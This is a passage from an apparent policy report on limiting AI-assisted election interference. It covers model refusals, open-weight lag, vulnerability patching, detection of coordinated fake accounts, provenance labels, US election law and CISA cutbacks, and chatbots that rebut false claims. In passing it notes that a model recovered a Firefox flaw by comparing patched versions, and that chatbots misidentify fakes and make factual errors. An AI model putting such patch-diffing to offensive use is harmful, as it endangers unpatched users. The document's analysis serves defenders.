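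These frameworks probably matter less to small attackers than refusals and bans do, because they mainly affect how a company releases future models, and people can already use models that are more persuasive than elite debaters. Persuasion is also hard to restrict without hindering legitimate uses, since a party that openly argues about the minimum wage needs the same skill as a covert campaign. Rules against deception, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, interfere less with those uses.

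### What a few months' delay is worth

None of these controls affects someone who runs an open-weight model, because the developer never receives their requests and so can't refuse them. At best, the controls delay attackers until open-weight models have the same abilities. Current estimates put that delay at four to ten months.

The delay before attackers can download a model as good as the newest one is more useful in computer security than for short political messages. In security, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws with the new model. For short political messages, the delay had ended by 2024, when even a small open-weight model was persuasive enough.

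The value of a delay also depends on its timing. Suppose open-weight models take seven months to match a new closed model. If a company releases the closed model in mid-April, attackers can't download an equally capable model before an election in early November. If the company releases it in January, they can download one in August and have almost three months to use it before the election.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

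Defenders gain from a head start only if they can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. In a critical review in November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger that were marked as fixed. The people who maintain the software had received reports of another 4,866, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. If they fixed 217 every six months, they would need about 11 years to clear the rest.

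The backlog may be less alarming than it looks from that calculation, since many reports could be recent and maintainers can deal with the most serious flaws first. But a maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. AI can help with these jobs, though a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports still has to decide which to trust.

A fix also protects nobody until people install it. An attacker may be able to work out what was wrong by comparing the old and new versions of a program, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Organisations that install updates quickly deny attackers this method, which takes relatively few resources.

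Installing updates quickly probably does more than any other technical defence to put small attackers at a disadvantage to large ones. A well-funded group can pay experts to look for unknown flaws, while a group with a few thousand dollars depends much more on targets that have not installed an existing fix. The $100,000 price of the HAWK research probably overstates the difference in cost between these two approaches, because flaws in ordinary software are easier to find than flaws in encryption.

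Defenders often have weeks or months before the first known attack on a flaw, but a local party office may have nobody responsible for installing updates. Software that updates itself would probably protect such an office better than more advice would.

### Fake accounts and coordination

Social media defences aim to make fake accounts more expensive, and AI reduces the cost of accounts much less than the cost of writing. A platform that makes accounts harder to get can therefore offset some of what attackers save by using AI.

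Identity checks make each new account more expensive, which should stop someone with a language model from faking an unlimited number of supporters. But most of the cost grows with the number of accounts, so it doesn't fall especially heavily on small groups. Checks also burden honest users, including dissidents and whistleblowers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Platforms can also look for accounts that act together. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits of the results. This method doesn't require a platform to decide whether a post is true or to recognise clumsy English, a clue that language models have largely removed.

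Anthropic's report, for example, describes a network of about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts that focused heavily on the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the country's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had changed the tone of each article to suit a different region, but the timing revealed that the sites were coordinated.

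Real political movements also post in bursts, so software that flags sudden coordination may flag genuine protesters. The software has less to detect in a small operation, so it may hurt large networks more than a person with a few accounts. But that person would reach fewer people, and could lose months of work if the platform removed the one account that had attracted followers.

Platforms don't always want to find fake accounts, because these accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that advertising markets and app stores could exclude platforms that fail to monitor coordination. They also warn that a government could misuse such rules to punish platforms it dislikes.

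### Labels and records of origin

Labelling a text as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelled messages were no less persuasive than unlabelled ones. This fits the debates with GPT-4, where people who suspected they were debating an AI did not clearly resist it more. A covert campaign would not label its own posts, so a platform would have to detect them before it could label them.

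A warning that an account belongs to a coordinated campaign might work better, because readers would learn that someone is trying to deceive them. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would mark posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. Hiding a post reduces exposure, whereas a label relies on people to discount what they have already read.

Companies can attach a record to an image file of where it came from. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires them to include such records in the images their tools generate and to offer free tools for detecting synthetic media. One weakness in the law, raised in Hendrix's interview with Norden, is that one company's tool doesn't have to be able to read another company's records, so someone who finds a suspicious image may not know which tool to use.

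Many people will ask a chatbot whether an image is real, and this works badly. When the Brennan Center's researchers showed chatbots AI-generated images, most failed to recognise them as such, even when the chatbots had made the images themselves. Some credited fakes to real photographers or linked them to real events. Ahmed reports that chatbots still failed when the researchers tested them again after the California law took effect. A voter who checks a fake this way may end up more convinced that it is real.

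Records of origin are more useful for proving that an image is genuine, or that it came from a particular company's tool, than for catching every fake. An image without a record could be an old photograph or come from a tool that doesn't add one. The records probably catch careless amateurs more often than professionals, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Election law and federal help

The law can impose very large penalties on an individual. Steve Kramer's fake Biden call led to a $6 million fine, which he refused to pay, a civil judgment, and a trial that ended in acquittal. The United States charged thirteen Russians over the 2016 campaign, yet apparent successors to the Internet Research Agency were still running operations in 2026. Legal penalties therefore deter people within reach of the courts much more than they deter a foreign state. The courts could reach many low-resource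 attackers if investigators could identify them.

American law in 2026 only partly covers AI in elections, and no federal law regulates its use in political adverts. California's transparency law applies to all AI-generated images, whether or not they concern an election.

States also had less federal help than before. In each federal election since 2018, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had set up a war room to exchange information quickly with state and local officials. The day before the 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that the agency would be largely absent on election day.

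Norden told Hendrix that election officials had also lost CISA's training and free security services, and that the federal government had stopped supporting a centre for sharing information about threats. More money would not immediately repair the damage. Norden said many officials would refuse it because they no longer trust the federal government, and the people they used to work with have gone.

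CISA renewed some of its support in September. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Arizona planned to accept federal help on election day, but some officials said the support came too late. The president's budget proposal for 2027 would cut the agency's funding by another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026).

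Small jurisdictions depended most on this help. In a 2026 Brennan Center survey, large majorities of local election officials wanted government to provide the services that federal agencies used to offer, including security training and help responding to incidents. The loss of this basic support probably helps weak attackers more than strong ones. A foreign intelligence service could probably have broken into a small county's computers even when CISA was helping to protect them, but a lone attacker might not have.

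The votes themselves are better protected. Nearly every American vote now leaves a paper record, with Louisiana the main exception, so officials can recount by hand if they suspect someone has tampered with a machine. An attacker could still delay results, steal files or take down a website.

### Chatbots that correct false claims

AI can also help voters reject false claims. In the Brennan Center's study, researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and pressed six chatbots to endorse the theories. All six disputed every theory. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, but Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of such claims, and Gemini to 18%.

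Chatbots also handled foreign propaganda well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the research company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. In some products, the AI summaries above search results were less reliable. Performance also depends heavily on the questions, as CASM Technology's less favourable result with Russian propaganda illustrates.

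The answers' details are less reliable than their conclusions. Half of the responses in the Brennan Center's study had an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig an election, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Mistakes like this could do real harm if a voter asks where or when to vote, so Anthropic directs users with such questions to a nonpartisan election service.

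Chatbots may also do worse on new rumours, because fewer people have written about them. Norden is fairly optimistic, since most election rumours repeat old themes such as rigged machines and fake ballots. But when a false story is about a local candidate, there may be no reliable reporting for a chatbot to find, and local contests are where a small attacker has the best chance of changing a result.

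An honest persuader can use the same skills as a dishonest one and should lose little by sticking to the truth, since true claims seem to work about as well as false ones. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that language models can shift even deep-seated beliefs. Norden noticed that chatbots often praised a suspicious user's patriotism before presenting the facts, which may make a correction easier to accept. But people who think a chatbot is politically biased are harder to persuade, and those who distrust elections may well distrust AI companies too.

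Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning AI swarms could cancel out malicious ones. Social media often rewards outrage, and honest groups can't pretend to be ordinary citizens without becoming deceptive themselves. It is also as hard to reach people with corrections as with propaganda. AISI surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to their vote. Even a perfectly accurate chatbot would therefore not have reached most of the electorate.
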